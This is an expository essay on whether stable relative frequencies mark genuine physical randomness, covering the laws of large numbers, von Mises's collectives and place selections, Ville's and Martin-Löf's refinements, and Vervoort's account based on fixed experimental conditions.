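# Stable Frequencies as the Test of Physical Randomness

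## Repeated trials, relative frequencies and the laws of large numbers

Frequency stabilisation, or statistical stability, is the tendency of the share of trials with a given outcome to settle near a constant as the trials accumulate. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, but over a long run the share of heads approaches a half and then changes very little. Dice show the same stability. The sex of the next child is also unpredictable, yet the share of boys born in a large country hardly changes from year to year. Repeated measurements of one quantity scatter, but their average steadies, and the French mathematician Joseph Fourier defined the true value as the limit of that average, according to Sheynin (2017), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*. No physicist can predict when a given atom of radium will decay, but about half of any visible speck of it will decay in 1,600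 years.

Many scientists, and some philosophers, treat this settling of frequencies as the test of whether an event has a probability. Philosophers of probability still dispute whether it deserves that role. The dispute starts from the law of large numbers, a mathematical result that people often take to explain the settling.

### Early observations

An event can be unpredictable and still be determined. In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), which contains the first law of large numbers, Jacob Bernoulli held that a die's position, velocity and distance from the board as it leaves the hand determine how it falls. He thought people class eclipses as necessary events and dice throws as chance ones only because astronomers have learned to calculate eclipses. He also wrote that "even the most stupid person" knows by instinct that many observations are a better guide than few.

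In *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), John Arbuthnot examined 82 years of London christenings and found that boys outnumbered girls in every year. Their share was lowest in 1703, at 50.3 per cent, and highest in 1661, at 53.6. Arbuthnot calculated that if a male majority had a probability of one half each year, the chance of 82 in a row would be one in about 4.8 × 10²⁴. He concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs", and that Providence was making up for the men who die in dangerous work.

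The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out a fair coin. A slightly biased coin would probably produce the same result without any guidance. If a coin lands heads with probability 18/35, a figure that Bernoulli's nephew Nicolaus used in an example of 1713, and is tossed 14,000 times a year, about the number of London christenings in the 1680s, the probability of a majority of heads in all 82 years is roughly 0.97.

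Pierre-Simon Laplace argued much the same a century later in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Boys and girls were born in the ratio of about 22 to 21 at both Naples and St Petersburg, and the explorer Alexander von Humboldt had found the same ratio in the American tropics. Laplace had also heard at the Paris post office that the number of letters thrown aside for defective addresses changed little from one ordinary year to the next, and the same was true in London. Some scholars had attributed the steady birth ratio to Providence, an explanation they presumably would not have extended to misaddressed letters. Laplace thought such regularity arises whenever events with fixed "possibilities" occur in great numbers. This explains the regularity only if births and misaddressed letters do have fixed possibilities, and Laplace's main reason for thinking so was that their ratios were steady.

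The name "law of large numbers" came from another French mathematician, Siméon Denis Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837). The share of lower-court judgements that the French royal courts upheld on appeal had varied very little over three years, and Poisson considered this a remarkable proof of the law, which he held to be universal.

### The weak law and the square-root rule

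A trial is one performance of a repeatable experiment, such as one toss, one birth or one measurement. If an outcome has occurred k times in n trials, its relative frequency is k/n. These frequencies have the limit p if, for any positive margin, however small, there is a trial after which k/n stays within that margin of p. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, points out that the existence of a limit is always an assumption, since nobody can observe infinitely many tosses. Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. For a series of trials to be independent, this product rule must hold for every selection of them, not just for pairs.

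Suppose an urn holds 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, and someone who does not know this draws one pebble at a time, putting it back before the next draw. Bernoulli asked whether the probability of coming close to the true ratio rises towards 1 as the draws go on, or levels off at some lower value, such as three quarters. The weak law of large numbers shows that it rises towards 1. If n trials are independent, each has the same probability p of the outcome, and the outcome occurs k times, then for any margin ε > 0 the probability that k/n differs from p by ε or more goes to zero as n grows.

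Bernoulli's proof was long. The short modern one rests on an inequality that usually carries the name of the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, though Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published it in 1853, fourteen years before Chebyshev did, as Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, recounts. Let Y be a quantity with mean μ, and let its variance be the average of its squared distance from μ. Then

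P(|Y − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ Var(Y)/ε².

The inequality holds because every value of Y lying ε or more from the mean adds at least ε² times its probability to the variance. So the variance is at least ε² times the total probability of these values, which is the inequality rearranged.

Now score each trial 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). When trials are independent their variances add, so the count k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², and k/n therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Putting this into the inequality gives

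P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²),

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. That is the weak law. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the bound 1/(4nε²) works even for someone who does not know p.

The proof assumes independence when it adds the variances. If every toss copied the first, k/n would stay at 0 or 1 however many tosses were made. *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev* (2021) notes that Chebyshev relied on this assumption in an 1846 paper without stating it.

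The short proof shows that the error becomes improbable, but it is a poor guide to how many draws this takes. Bernoulli calculated that 25,550 draws would make it a thousand times more likely than not that the share of white pebbles lies between 29/50 and 31/50. Seneta calculated that Chebyshev's sharper bounds of 1846 reduce this to 12,242. The bell-curve approximation reduces it to about 6,500, whereas the inequality above requires about 600,000.

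The typical error, or standard deviation, is a better guide. It is the square root of the variance. For a fair coin tossed n times, it is 0.5/√n for the frequency of heads and 0.5√n for the number of heads.

| Tosses | Typical error in the frequency of heads | Typical error in the number of heads | Probability of exactly half heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.008 |
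| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.0008 |

With a hundred times as many tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads is typically ten times closer to one half, though the number of heads tends to move further from half the number of tosses. The frequency settles even though later tosses do not make up for earlier ones. Suppose the first 100 tosses give 60 heads, ten too many. The best forecast for the next 9,900 is 4,950 heads, which makes 5,010 in 10,000, a frequency of 0.501. After a million tosses the forecast is 500,010 heads and a frequency of 0.50001. The forecast still includes the ten extra heads, but they are a much smaller share of the total. Laplace wrote that the irregular causes "destroy each other mutually" over a great number of draws, which is at best half right, because they cancel enough to steady the proportion but not the count.

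People are often surprised by the last column of the table, which shows that a longer series is less likely to match the true ratio exactly. Arbuthnot had noticed that the chance of an even split is 1/2 with two two-sided dice but only 63/256 with ten. For the same reason, Bernoulli warned that the theorem concerns a band around the true ratio, as narrow as anyone likes, and not the ratio itself.

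An error larger than the expected size calls for an explanation. Between 1745 and 1784, the Paris registers recorded 393,386 baptisms of boys and 377,555 of girls, a ratio closer to 25 to 24 than to 22 to 21. For that many births, even this small difference is more than twice the typical error, and Laplace put the odds at 238 to 1 that it had some particular cause. Laplace concluded that the cause was the foundling hospital. Families in the provinces saw some advantage in keeping their boys and sent a disproportionate number of girls to Paris, and the hospital's registers supported this explanation.

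Poisson extended the theorem to trials whose probabilities differ. The frequency then comes close to the average of those probabilities, but that average need not approach a limit, and if it keeps changing, so does the frequency. Seneta therefore describes the result as a loss of variability rather than a tendency to stability. To conclude that the frequency settles at one value, one must first assume a good deal of constancy.

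### The theorem and the empirical law

The derivation assumes that trials are independent and that the probability p is the same at every trial. Its conclusion is about another probability, that of a large error, so it does not show that a real coin will behave this way. The empirical law of large numbers is the separate claim that frequencies do in fact settle when people repeat an experiment under the same conditions. *The 'Empirical Law of Large Numbers' or 'The Stability of Frequencies'* (Freudenthal, 1972) discusses the custom of opening probability courses with this law, generally as a story about a coin.

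Poisson did not clearly separate the law of large numbers as an empirical fact from the law as a mathematical theorem. His book first presents the law as an empirical fact that the examples have put beyond refutation, and later offers a proof of what had until then been "a fact learned by experience". But a proof cannot replace experience here, because its premises have to come from experience. The book's translator, Oscar Sheynin, remarks that statisticians continued to understand the law in Poisson's loose way for decades.

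The law of large numbers is no help if we try to avoid the gap by defining probability as the limit of a frequency, as Richard von Mises did. Prosper (2018) explains why in *Probability and Statistical Inference*, a set of lectures for particle physicists. The theorem contains two probabilities: p, and the probability that k/n strays from p in a long series of trials. If the second is also a limiting frequency, it must be the frequency of straying in a long sequence of such series. Connecting that frequency with its limit requires applying the theorem again, which introduces a third probability, and so on. Prosper stops the regress by reading the outer probability as a degree of belief. This works, but the theorem then describes only what a reasonable person should expect of the coin, and the coin may behave differently.

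Bernoulli's more practical solution was to treat a high enough probability as certainty. He suggested that the authorities might set the threshold for judges at 99/100 or 999/1000. This rule is sensible for a court, but in an argument about nature it is an extra premise that the theorem does not supply.

The strong law of large numbers, which had to wait for the measure theory of the twentieth century, may look as if it closes the gap. For independent trials with the same p, it gives

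P(k/n has the limit p) = 1.

The weak law concerns one large n at a time, so it leaves open whether a series that is close to p at the millionth toss will stray again later. The strong law concerns whole infinite series, and says that those whose frequencies converge to p have total probability one. Series whose frequencies do not converge to p still exist. One is heads for ever. Another is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each block twice as long as the last, where the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds. Probability zero cannot mean impossible, since for a fair coin every individual infinite series has probability zero, including whichever one occurs.

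Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, stress the further difficulty that "negligible" is always relative to a probability measure. The series in which the limiting frequency of heads is 0.6 have probability zero if the coin is fair and probability one if the coin has a 0.6 probability of heads. Dismissing them as negligible therefore requires already having the right measure, which is what was in question.

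Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that any attempt to derive the empirical law from the theorem is bound to fail, and they seem clearly right. They add that no finite body of data could refute the empirical law, which makes belief in it a matter of faith. That is true of the claim about limits, but scientists mostly rely on a more modest claim, that frequencies in long finite series agree about as well as the square-root rule predicts. Data can show this claim to be wrong, as they did for Laplace. The French ratio of 22 boys to 21 girls came from 215,599 births from 1800 to 1802. Among 5.7 million births from 1817 to 1822, the ratio was about 16 to 15. The share of boys had changed by 0.004, when chance should have produced a difference of about 0.001. Laplace admitted that the comparison of births with draws from an urn was "not rigorously exact".

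If a device strictly alternates heads and tails, its frequency of heads settles at one half much faster than a fair coin's, even though each toss depends completely on the one before. So a stable frequency, even one that matches the expected value, does not by itself establish the conditions of the law of large numbers, such as independence.

In the 1972 essay that opens Tutubalin and Alimov's *On Applied Mathematical Statistics* (2011), the Russian probabilist Valery Tutubalin writes that experimenters must work long to keep their conditions steady before they achieve statistical stability. On the accepted view of quantum mechanics, stability is the most they can achieve, since no amount of care will make every result the same. Tutubalin grants that one can test independence, but only partially. In a later paper, Tutubalin remarked that two hundred years had brought no progress on the basic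 problem of when stability emerges.

That problem combines two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a stable frequency is evidence of a probability that belongs to the coin or the atom, or merely of a regularity in the record so far. The second is why frequencies stabilize at all, and why they do so in things as different as coin tosses, a city's births and the decay of radium.

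## Von Mises: stable frequencies and the impossibility of a gambling system

Richard von Mises (1883–1953), an applied mathematician known for his work in mechanics, took the settling of frequencies as an observed fact, rather than trying to derive it from the law of large numbers, and defined probability by it. He published the theory in 1919 and defended it for the rest of his life, notably in the book *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Mises, Richard von* records that others, such as the logician John Venn, had already equated probability with long-run frequency. Von Mises added a second condition, so in his theory a series of outcomes has probabilities only if its frequencies settle and no gambler can do better by choosing when to bet.

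### A science of mass phenomena

Von Mises regarded probability theory as a science of the same kind as geometry or mechanics. Its subject is mass phenomena, meaning repeated events, such as throws of a die, or large numbers of similar things, such as the members of a population. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, he refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that question belongs to no series of repeated observations. People may still call such things probable, but this doesn't undermine the theory any more than everyday uses of the word "energy" undermine physics.

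For von Mises, an event has a probability only as a member of a collective, his term for an endless series of outcomes that satisfies two axioms. His slogan was "first the collective, then the probability". One event can belong to several collectives. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen, who defends von Mises in *Roots of Randomness*, gives the example of a woman who may die at 40. Death at that age has one frequency among female heavy smokers and another among drivers of sports cars. On von Mises's view, the woman herself has no probability of dying at 40.

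Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* presents the case against it. If a coin has a two-to-one bias towards heads, a reasonable person will be two-thirds confident of heads before the next toss. The obvious explanation is that this toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, whether or not anyone ever tosses the coin again. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that we do have the concept of a single-case chance, and that if we cannot understand it, "so much the worse for us". The comparison with energy is a fair reply to Lewis, since a common concept need not be a scientific one, but it is a weaker reply to the coin example. If someone melts the coin down after one toss, there is no series, and von Mises can only talk about tosses that nobody made. This is one of several difficulties that Alan Hájek has raised for frequency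 theories.

A more obvious objection is that no real series is endless. Von Mises answered that no real line is endless either, yet geometry is about infinite lines. But a short segment of a straight line determines the rest, while the first million tosses of a coin place no restriction on the limit. To apply the theory, one must also assume that frequencies get close to their limits fairly early. A textbook that von Mises's widow, Hilda Geiringer, edited after his death states this assumption openly. Van Lambalgen knows of no comparable passage in the books von Mises wrote himself.

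### The two axioms

Score each toss of a coin 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and call the scores x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The limit axiom requires the frequency of heads to have a limit p:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n → p as n grows.

The probability of heads in that collective is p by definition.

The randomness axiom concerns place selections. A place selection is a rule that picks some trials and skips the rest, and it has to settle whether to pick a trial without using that trial's outcome. It may use the trial's number and all the earlier outcomes. Let sₙ be 1 if the rule picks trial n and 0 if it skips it. If an admissible rule picks infinitely many trials, the frequency of heads among them must have the same limit as before:

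(s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ)/(s₁ + … + sₙ) → p as n grows.

When an experiment has more than two outcomes, von Mises likewise required the ratio between the frequencies of any two of them to stay the same under selection, once all trials with other outcomes are removed. This gives him the usual rule for conditional probabilities.

A place selection corresponds to a gambler's rule for deciding when to bet. One gambler bets only after nine heads in a row. Another bets only on prime-numbered tosses. A third tosses a second coin and bets on the first whenever the second lands heads. Experience suggests that none of them will do better than someone who bets on every toss. Von Mises compared the axiom that no gambling system can succeed to the conservation of energy, which physicists can also express as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.

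The series heads, tails, heads, tails, repeated forever, shows what the randomness axiom adds. The frequency of heads has the limit 1/2, so the series satisfies the limit axiom. But every odd-numbered toss lands heads, so the frequency of heads among those tosses is 1, and a gambler who bets on heads at each of them always wins. The series therefore fails the randomness axiom and is not a collective. In von Mises's terminology, heads has a limiting frequency in it but no probability.

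The ordinary rules of calculation depend on this. If heads has probability p, two heads in a row should have probability p². In the alternating series, heads has the limiting frequency 1/2, but two heads in a row never occur. In a collective, the rule can be proved by dividing the series into pairs of tosses. The odd-numbered tosses form a place selection, so the share of pairs that begin with heads has the limit p. The even-numbered tosses that directly follow heads form another, so among the pairs that begin with heads, the share that also end with heads has the limit p. The share of all pairs that are two heads therefore has the limit p².

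Nearly all mathematicians now use the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which treat probability as an undefined quantity and independence as a separate assumption. Von Mises can derive the independence of successive tosses of one coin, but he too has to assume independence for two different coins.

The proof also works backwards, and this seems to me the best argument for the randomness axiom.

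Suppose someone takes probability to be limiting frequency and multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 to find that each of the four possible results of a pair of fair coin tosses has probability 1/4. Then heads must have frequency 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 among the odd-numbered tosses, and (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 among the even-numbered tosses that follow heads. So anyone who multiplies frequencies this way has already assumed that heads has the same frequency in these selections as in the whole series. The philosopher of physics Louis Vervoort nevertheless considers the axiom of randomness unnecessary.

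Von Mises gave a less familiar example. Two players play sets of three games, and whoever wins more games wins the set. If one of them wins each game with probability p, that player wins a set with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.648 when p is 0.6. But real players stop once someone has won two games, and the next game starts a new set. This divides the same series of games into different sets, yet everyone expects the player to win the same share of sets either way. Von Mises's explanation was that the decision to stop depends only on past games, so place selections can handle it. He went too far in adding that no rival theory could deal with the problem, since anyone who assumes that the games are independent can solve it easily.

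### Which rules are admissible

The German mathematician Erich Kamke argued that no collective can exist unless its probabilities are all 0 or 1. Among all possible lists of increasing whole numbers, one gives exactly the positions at which a particular series has heads. Using that list as the rule for selecting trials leaves only heads, so the frequency of heads changes to 1.

Von Mises replied that such a rule does use the outcomes of the trials it picks. In 1919 he had himself used much the same reasoning to prove that no formula can generate a collective. As van Lambalgen explains, Kamke thought of all infinite series as already existing, along with lists of where their heads occur, whereas von Mises thought of a collective as growing toss by toss, so that nobody has the list when bets are placed. This reply works for actual gambling, but it does not produce a precise definition. Kamke's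 list, taken simply as a list of numbers, looks no different from the list of primes, so the definition must restrict which rules are allowed.

Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested, in effect, admitting only rules that pick a trial when the last few outcomes match a fixed pattern. This test is too weak. The binary numbers written in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) and run together form a series that passes it for every such rule, though anyone can work out the next digit. Von Mises did not accept that a predictable series could be random.

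Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, found a solution that satisfied von Mises. He showed that for any countable set of rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and any p between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many series whose limiting frequency is p and stays p under every rule in the set. With independent tosses, the limiting frequency stays p under any given rule except on a set of series with total probability zero. Countably many such sets combined still have probability zero, so for nearly all series the limiting frequency stays p under every rule.

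Wald also showed how to construct a series that passes. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) explains the method for a finite set of rules and p = 1/2. Before writing each outcome, we check which rules would pick the coming trial. The first time a particular combination of rules occurs, we write heads, the second time tails, then heads again, and so on.

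Take two rules, "pick odd-numbered trials" and "pick any trial that follows heads". The first trial is odd and follows nothing, so only the odd-number rule picks it, and the outcome is heads. Only the after-heads rule picks the second trial, which is heads as well. Both rules pick the third, a new combination, so it is heads again. Only the after-heads rule picks the fourth, for the second time, and it is tails. Carrying on like this gives

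heads, heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails,

and then the same eight outcomes for ever. Half of all the outcomes are heads. So are half of the odd-numbered ones, and half of those that follow heads. The series passes both rules, although a child could predict it, and a third rule that picks every eighth trial would expose it at once. With more rules the pattern becomes more complicated, and Wald extended the method to a countable infinity of them by adding new rules one at a time, at very long intervals.

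Wald's result shows that the theory is consistent as people use it. Any calculation needs only a few place selections, and any system of arithmetic can express only countably many. Von Mises embraced the result. By then he read the randomness axiom as an agreement to assume, in each problem, that the series keeps the same limiting frequencies under whatever selections the problem requires. Van Lambalgen thinks this is enough for calculating but does not explain why the calculations work. Someone could always have chosen a different calculation, and the coin's results would have had to keep the same limiting frequencies under the selections it required as well.

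In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed admitting exactly the rules that a computer program could carry out. A gambler needs a way to work out when to bet, and a system can exist as a mathematical function without providing one. There are only countably many programs, so by Wald's theorem some series pass them all. No program can generate one of these series, because a gambler could use the same program to find the heads. Kamke's list of heads exists, but Church's rules exclude it because no program can produce it.

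Church's definition is precise, but it is doubtful that computability is the right restriction. The gambler who consults a second coin is not running a program, yet his selection should also leave the frequencies unchanged, because the second coin has no physical connection with the first. Van Lambalgen therefore regards physical independence as the basic idea and computable rules as one instance of it. Fröhlich and colleagues likewise see no compelling reason to treat the computable rules as the universal standard, and follow von Mises in making randomness relative to rules chosen for the problem. Both positions are reasonable, though they make it a matter of judgement whether a given series is random.

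### Ville's series

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the running frequency of heads will, with probability one, approach one half while being above it infinitely often and below it infinitely often. Place selections cannot guarantee this fluctuation. In 1936 the French mathematician Jean Ville announced, without giving an example, that no countable set of rules can exclude every property that has probability zero. Maurice Fréchet, another French mathematician, published the first example in 1938. For any countable set of rules, some series passes them all with limit 1/2, but its running frequency of heads never drops below one half.

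The eight-outcome series above is a small example, since tails never outnumber heads in it. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that Wald's method always has this effect when p is 1/2. The method interleaves many alternating series that each begin with heads, so tails can never outnumber heads.

A gambler can exploit such a series by staking one unit on heads at every toss. The winnings after n tosses are the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is never negative. If the series passes all of Church's rules, the winnings must also exceed any given sum at some point. Otherwise there would be a highest level to which they kept returning, and from some toss onwards they would never rise above it. Every later toss made at that level would then have to be tails, and a simple rule could pick out those tosses. Place selections do not reveal the gambler's advantage because the average gain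 per toss shrinks to zero.

Ville's remedy was to replace place selections with betting strategies, which he called martingales. The gambler starts with one unit, may vary the stake, and never stakes more than the capital in hand. If m(x) is the capital after a string of outcomes x, fair odds require

m(x) = ½[m(x followed by heads) + m(x followed by tails)].

Ville proved that for any set of series with probability zero, some strategy makes unlimited money on every series in the set. One strategy can therefore rule out any chosen type of behaviour that has probability zero, including a frequency that stays on one side of its limit.

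Fréchet's example comes from a 1937 conference in Geneva, where he used Ville's result against von Mises. Wald protested that critics who had said the theory excluded too many series now said it excluded too few. Von Mises, who was absent, wrote that he accepted the theorem but did not see it as an objection. He also admitted that he did not understand Ville's theory of martingales. Most of the mathematicians present preferred Kolmogorov's axioms, and research on collectives soon dwindled.

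### Martin-Löf's tests

Von Mises's axioms may let in too many series. In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed excluding only those probability-zero properties that a computer program can detect. Excluding all of them would leave no series, because each individual series has probability zero.

A Martin-Löf test for a fair coin is a program that produces a list of finite strings of outcomes for each whole number k. The probability that a fair coin's series begins with some string on list k must be at most 1/2ᵏ. A series fails the test if, for every k, it begins with some string on list k. The test works like a statistical significance test whose threshold gets stricter as k grows. A series is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test. Martin-Löf proved that there is a universal test, such that any series that passes it passes all the others, and that a fair coin produces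 a random series with probability one.

Ville's series fails a simple test. For a fair coin and even n, the probability that tails never take the lead in the first n tosses equals the probability of exactly half heads, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For each k, the program chooses a length at which this probability is below 1/2ᵏ and lists all strings of that length in which tails never lead. Ville's series begins with a string from each list.

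Wald had come close to the same definition. In answer to Fréchet, he suggested disqualifying any series from which certain rules pick infinitely many trials. For each of these rules, the series it disqualifies together have probability zero. Bienvenu and colleagues note that if all the computable rules of this kind are used, the remaining series are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Nobody seems to have taken up Wald's suggestion at the time.

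Martin-Löf's definition of a random series is better than Church's, but it cannot replace collectives for von Mises's purpose. He wanted them to explain what the probabilities of a fair coin are, and every test in Martin-Löf's definition already assumes those probabilities.

### The reply to Ville

In reply to Ville, van Lambalgen argues that von Mises introduced infinite series, which nobody will ever observe, to derive results about long finite series. Von Mises's axioms yield the finite versions of the standard theorems, including the one that describes how far a frequency swings to either side of its limit. The infinite version of that theorem does not follow from the axioms, but no observation could bear on it.

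Fréchet had also found it arbitrary that von Mises insisted on one theorem that holds with probability one, the strong law of large numbers, while letting another fail. This misreads von Mises. The frequencies in a collective converge because an axiom based on experience requires it, not because the strong law makes convergence overwhelmingly probable. Whether another theorem assigns probability one to some further property is a separate matter.

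The complaint about gambling is harder to answer, and van Lambalgen concedes it. Von Mises presented the randomness axiom as the impossibility of a gambling system, but Ville described a gambling system that the axiom does not exclude. Van Lambalgen considers the flaw minor, because the axiom is meant to make the calculations work and is strong enough for that. That seems right, but it means the axiom is a tool for deriving probabilities and no longer a full account of randomness.

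A stricter definition would not protect gamblers completely either. Van Lambalgen imagines a casino that issues a new coin every day, each slightly biased in favour of the house, with the bias shrinking towards zero. An inspector records one toss of each day's coin. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of the day, the record will very probably pass Church's test and fail Martin-Löf's. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead, the record can pass both, and the house still has an edge every day. The inspector's mistake is to treat one toss of each of many coins as evidence about many tosses of one coin. These are different collectives, and in von Mises's theory an inference from one to the other needs a further assumption.

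### Settling as a brute fact

Von Mises claimed that in games of chance and many other mass phenomena, frequencies settle and selection does not change them, but he explained neither fact. Popper and Fréchet hoped to explain why frequencies settle. They took the probability p to be a physical characteristic of a coin, used the law of large numbers to show that frequencies far from p have a probability at or near zero, and added that such improbable results do not occur in practice. Von Mises objected that in this last step they were already interpreting probabilities near 0 and 1 as frequencies. If "very improbable" may mean "very rare", he saw no reason not to give every other probability a frequency meaning from the start.

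Von Mises also objected that a set of series is negligible only relative to a chosen measure. If we score each throw of a die 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, the measure that mathematicians commonly use for series of 0s and 1s makes it almost certain that half of all throws are sixes.

For von Mises, then, a stable frequency that also stays the same under place selection is the probability itself, not evidence of some further quantity behind it. Yet he described the probability of throwing a six as a physical property of the die, like its weight or electrical conductivity. Van Lambalgen observes that this idea plays no part in the definition, and it is hard to see how it could. The theory contains nothing about the shape of a die or the way people throw it, so it gives no reason to expect a lopsided die to have different frequencies from a regular one. It only supplies rules for deriving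 some frequencies from others, such as those for sets of games from those for single games.

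## Vervoort: stable frequencies and unpredictable outcomes under fixed conditions

Louis Vervoort, a physicist and philosopher, keeps von Mises's idea that probabilities are stable frequencies but makes the physical arrangement part of the definition. He first did this in *A detailed interpretation of probability, and its link with quantum mechanics* (2010) and restated the account in *A unified interpretation of probability* (September 2026). He also drops von Mises's randomness axiom. In his account, an event is genuinely probabilistic if its frequencies settle under fixed conditions and nobody can predict its individual outcomes.

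Vervoort is strongest on the fixed conditions. He says much less about what makes an outcome unpredictable, which matters because unpredictability has to partly replace the randomness axiom.

### The two definitions

Vervoort distinguishes three parts of a die throw, which are the die (the test object), the hand that shakes and throws it (the initiating system), and the table and eye that stop it and read the upper face (the observing system). Changing any of them can change the frequencies, as can throwing the die in water or putting glue on the table. When a nucleus decays, nobody starts the process, so the surroundings, such as the temperature and pressure, take the place of the hand and the table. The whole arrangement is usually called a chance set-up.

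Let T be the test object, C the conditions that the rest of the set-up provides, and R₁, …, R_J the possible outcomes. Let δ be a precision, such as 0.01, and let n_j be the number of times that R_j occurs in n trials. The set-up shows frequency stabilisation with precision δ if and only if

(i) it is possible to repeat the trial on T n times under identical conditions C, with n large enough for the precision δ; and

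(ii) as n grows, each ratio n_j/n converges to within δ of a constant P_j.

The second definition is of probability. Only the outcomes of a set-up that shows frequency stabilisation have probabilities, and their values, with precision δ, are

P(R_j) = n_j/n, for n large enough for the frequencies to have settled within δ.

The repetition only has to be possible. Physicists accepted a formula for the probabilities of different molecular speeds in a gas without measuring the speeds directly, because they could test its consequences for other quantities. But Vervoort, like von Mises, denies that an event nobody could repeat, such as a particular dictator starting a world war, has a probability.

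A puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1888 shows why the starting conditions belong in the definition. The task is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If a spinner picks the two ends of the chord, the answer is 1/3. The triangle with one corner at the first end divides the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite that corner. If we instead pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, and if we pick its midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. (Vervoort mistakenly writes "shorter" instead of "longer", but he gives these same figures.) On his account this is not a paradox, because these are three different set-ups and the probability doesn't exist until someone chooses one of them.

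### A precision in place of a limit

Vervoort has no objection to von Mises's endless series. He sees the limit of a frequency as an idealisation like the electric field, which physicists define by the force that would act on a tiny charge if it were there. He prefers to specify a precision instead of a limit mainly because this covers more cases. The share of rainy days in a city has no useful limit, because the climate changes, but for some decades it may stay within a margin that meteorologists accept. In simpler systems, people can make the margin as small as they like by adding trials.

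If δ is 0.5, every coin passes the test, because every frequency lies within 0.5 of one half. So δ has to be reasonably small, and Vervoort leaves it to each field to decide what is reasonable. Whether rain has a probability then depends partly on how much accuracy people want. That is sensible advice for a meteorologist, but it is hard to reconcile with Vervoort's view that probability is an objective feature of nature.

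The second definition also doesn't pick out a single number. Two people who toss the same coin may get frequencies of 0.497 and 0.504, and each figure is the probability of heads to within 0.01. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, defends a similar account and accepts this consequence. With a given tolerance for error, 0.5001 describes a coin as well as 0.5 does, and people choose between them by convention. Vervoort prefers to say that "the" probability is the value for which δ goes to zero and n to infinity. But this value is von Mises's limit, so although we can use the precision to measure a probability, we are not much closer than von Mises was to saying what a probability is.

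### Dice, walks and oil droplets

Vervoort considers a die that slowly turns to vapour, more on one side than on the other. He holds that its outcomes have no probabilities, because their frequencies would jump erratically from one value to another. The running frequencies would actually drift, since after 1,000 throws one more throw changes them by less than 0.001, but drift is enough for his conclusion. The die also does not meet the first clause of his definition, because it is not the same object from one throw to the next.

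If someone always places the die on the table with the ace up, the ace has a frequency of 1 from the start and the other faces have a frequency of 0. This case satisfies both definitions. Vervoort calls such cases trivially probabilistic and adds the requirement of unpredictability to set them apart.

Many things that look random fail the test. In the 2010 paper, Vervoort gives the length of his Sunday walks as an example. It varies unpredictably, but he has lazy years, and he will walk less as he ages and eventually stop. The number of patients in a hospital ward may change permanently when a new vaccine arrives. The ratios people calculate in such cases can be useful for planning, but he would call them quasi-probabilities.

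Vervoort's best example comes from fluid mechanics. Yves Couder and other physicists found that a small drop of oil can bounce on a vibrating film of oil so fast that it seems to hover, and can travel sideways across the film for as long as the vibration lasts. This happens only within narrow ranges of the frequency and strength of the vibration, the size of the drop, the shape of the bath and the viscosity of the oil. Otherwise the drop moves erratically or merges with the film. When the conditions are right, the frequency with which a drop passes through a given region stabilizes. According to Vervoort, finding these conditions took the physicists weeks, months and possibly years. A newcomer who had not found them after weeks of work might conclude that the drops have no probabilities, or, more cautiously, that she had not yet found the conditions under which they do.

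No two throws of a die start in exactly the same way, so the "identical" conditions in the first definition must be the ones that an experimenter can write down in a protocol, such as "throw roughly like this, onto a table". Vervoort considers throws alike enough if stable frequencies emerge. He also holds that when frequencies fail to settle in an experiment known to be probabilistic, physicists should look for a disturbing cause and keep the law that frequencies stabilise under identical conditions. Together, these claims mean that no evidence could refute the law, because whether conditions count as identical depends on whether frequencies settle under them.

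The account has empirical content because other laboratories can repeat a protocol. Once the droplet physicists have published their settings, another laboratory can use them and check whether it finds the same frequencies. Vervoort's slogan, "same experiment, same probabilities", can therefore turn out to be false for any particular protocol.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Vervoort does not define "unpredictable", and suggests that another word for the disorder of random outcomes might do instead. The philosopher Antony Eagle defines the term in *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005). For Eagle, a prediction assigns a probability to each later state of a system, based on what the predictor can observe of its present state, what they can calculate, which theory they accept, and how far ahead they are predicting. An event is unpredictable if the best available prediction gives it a probability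 below 1.

Randomness is the extreme case, in which knowing the present state makes no difference at all:

P(event | theory and present state) = P(event | theory).

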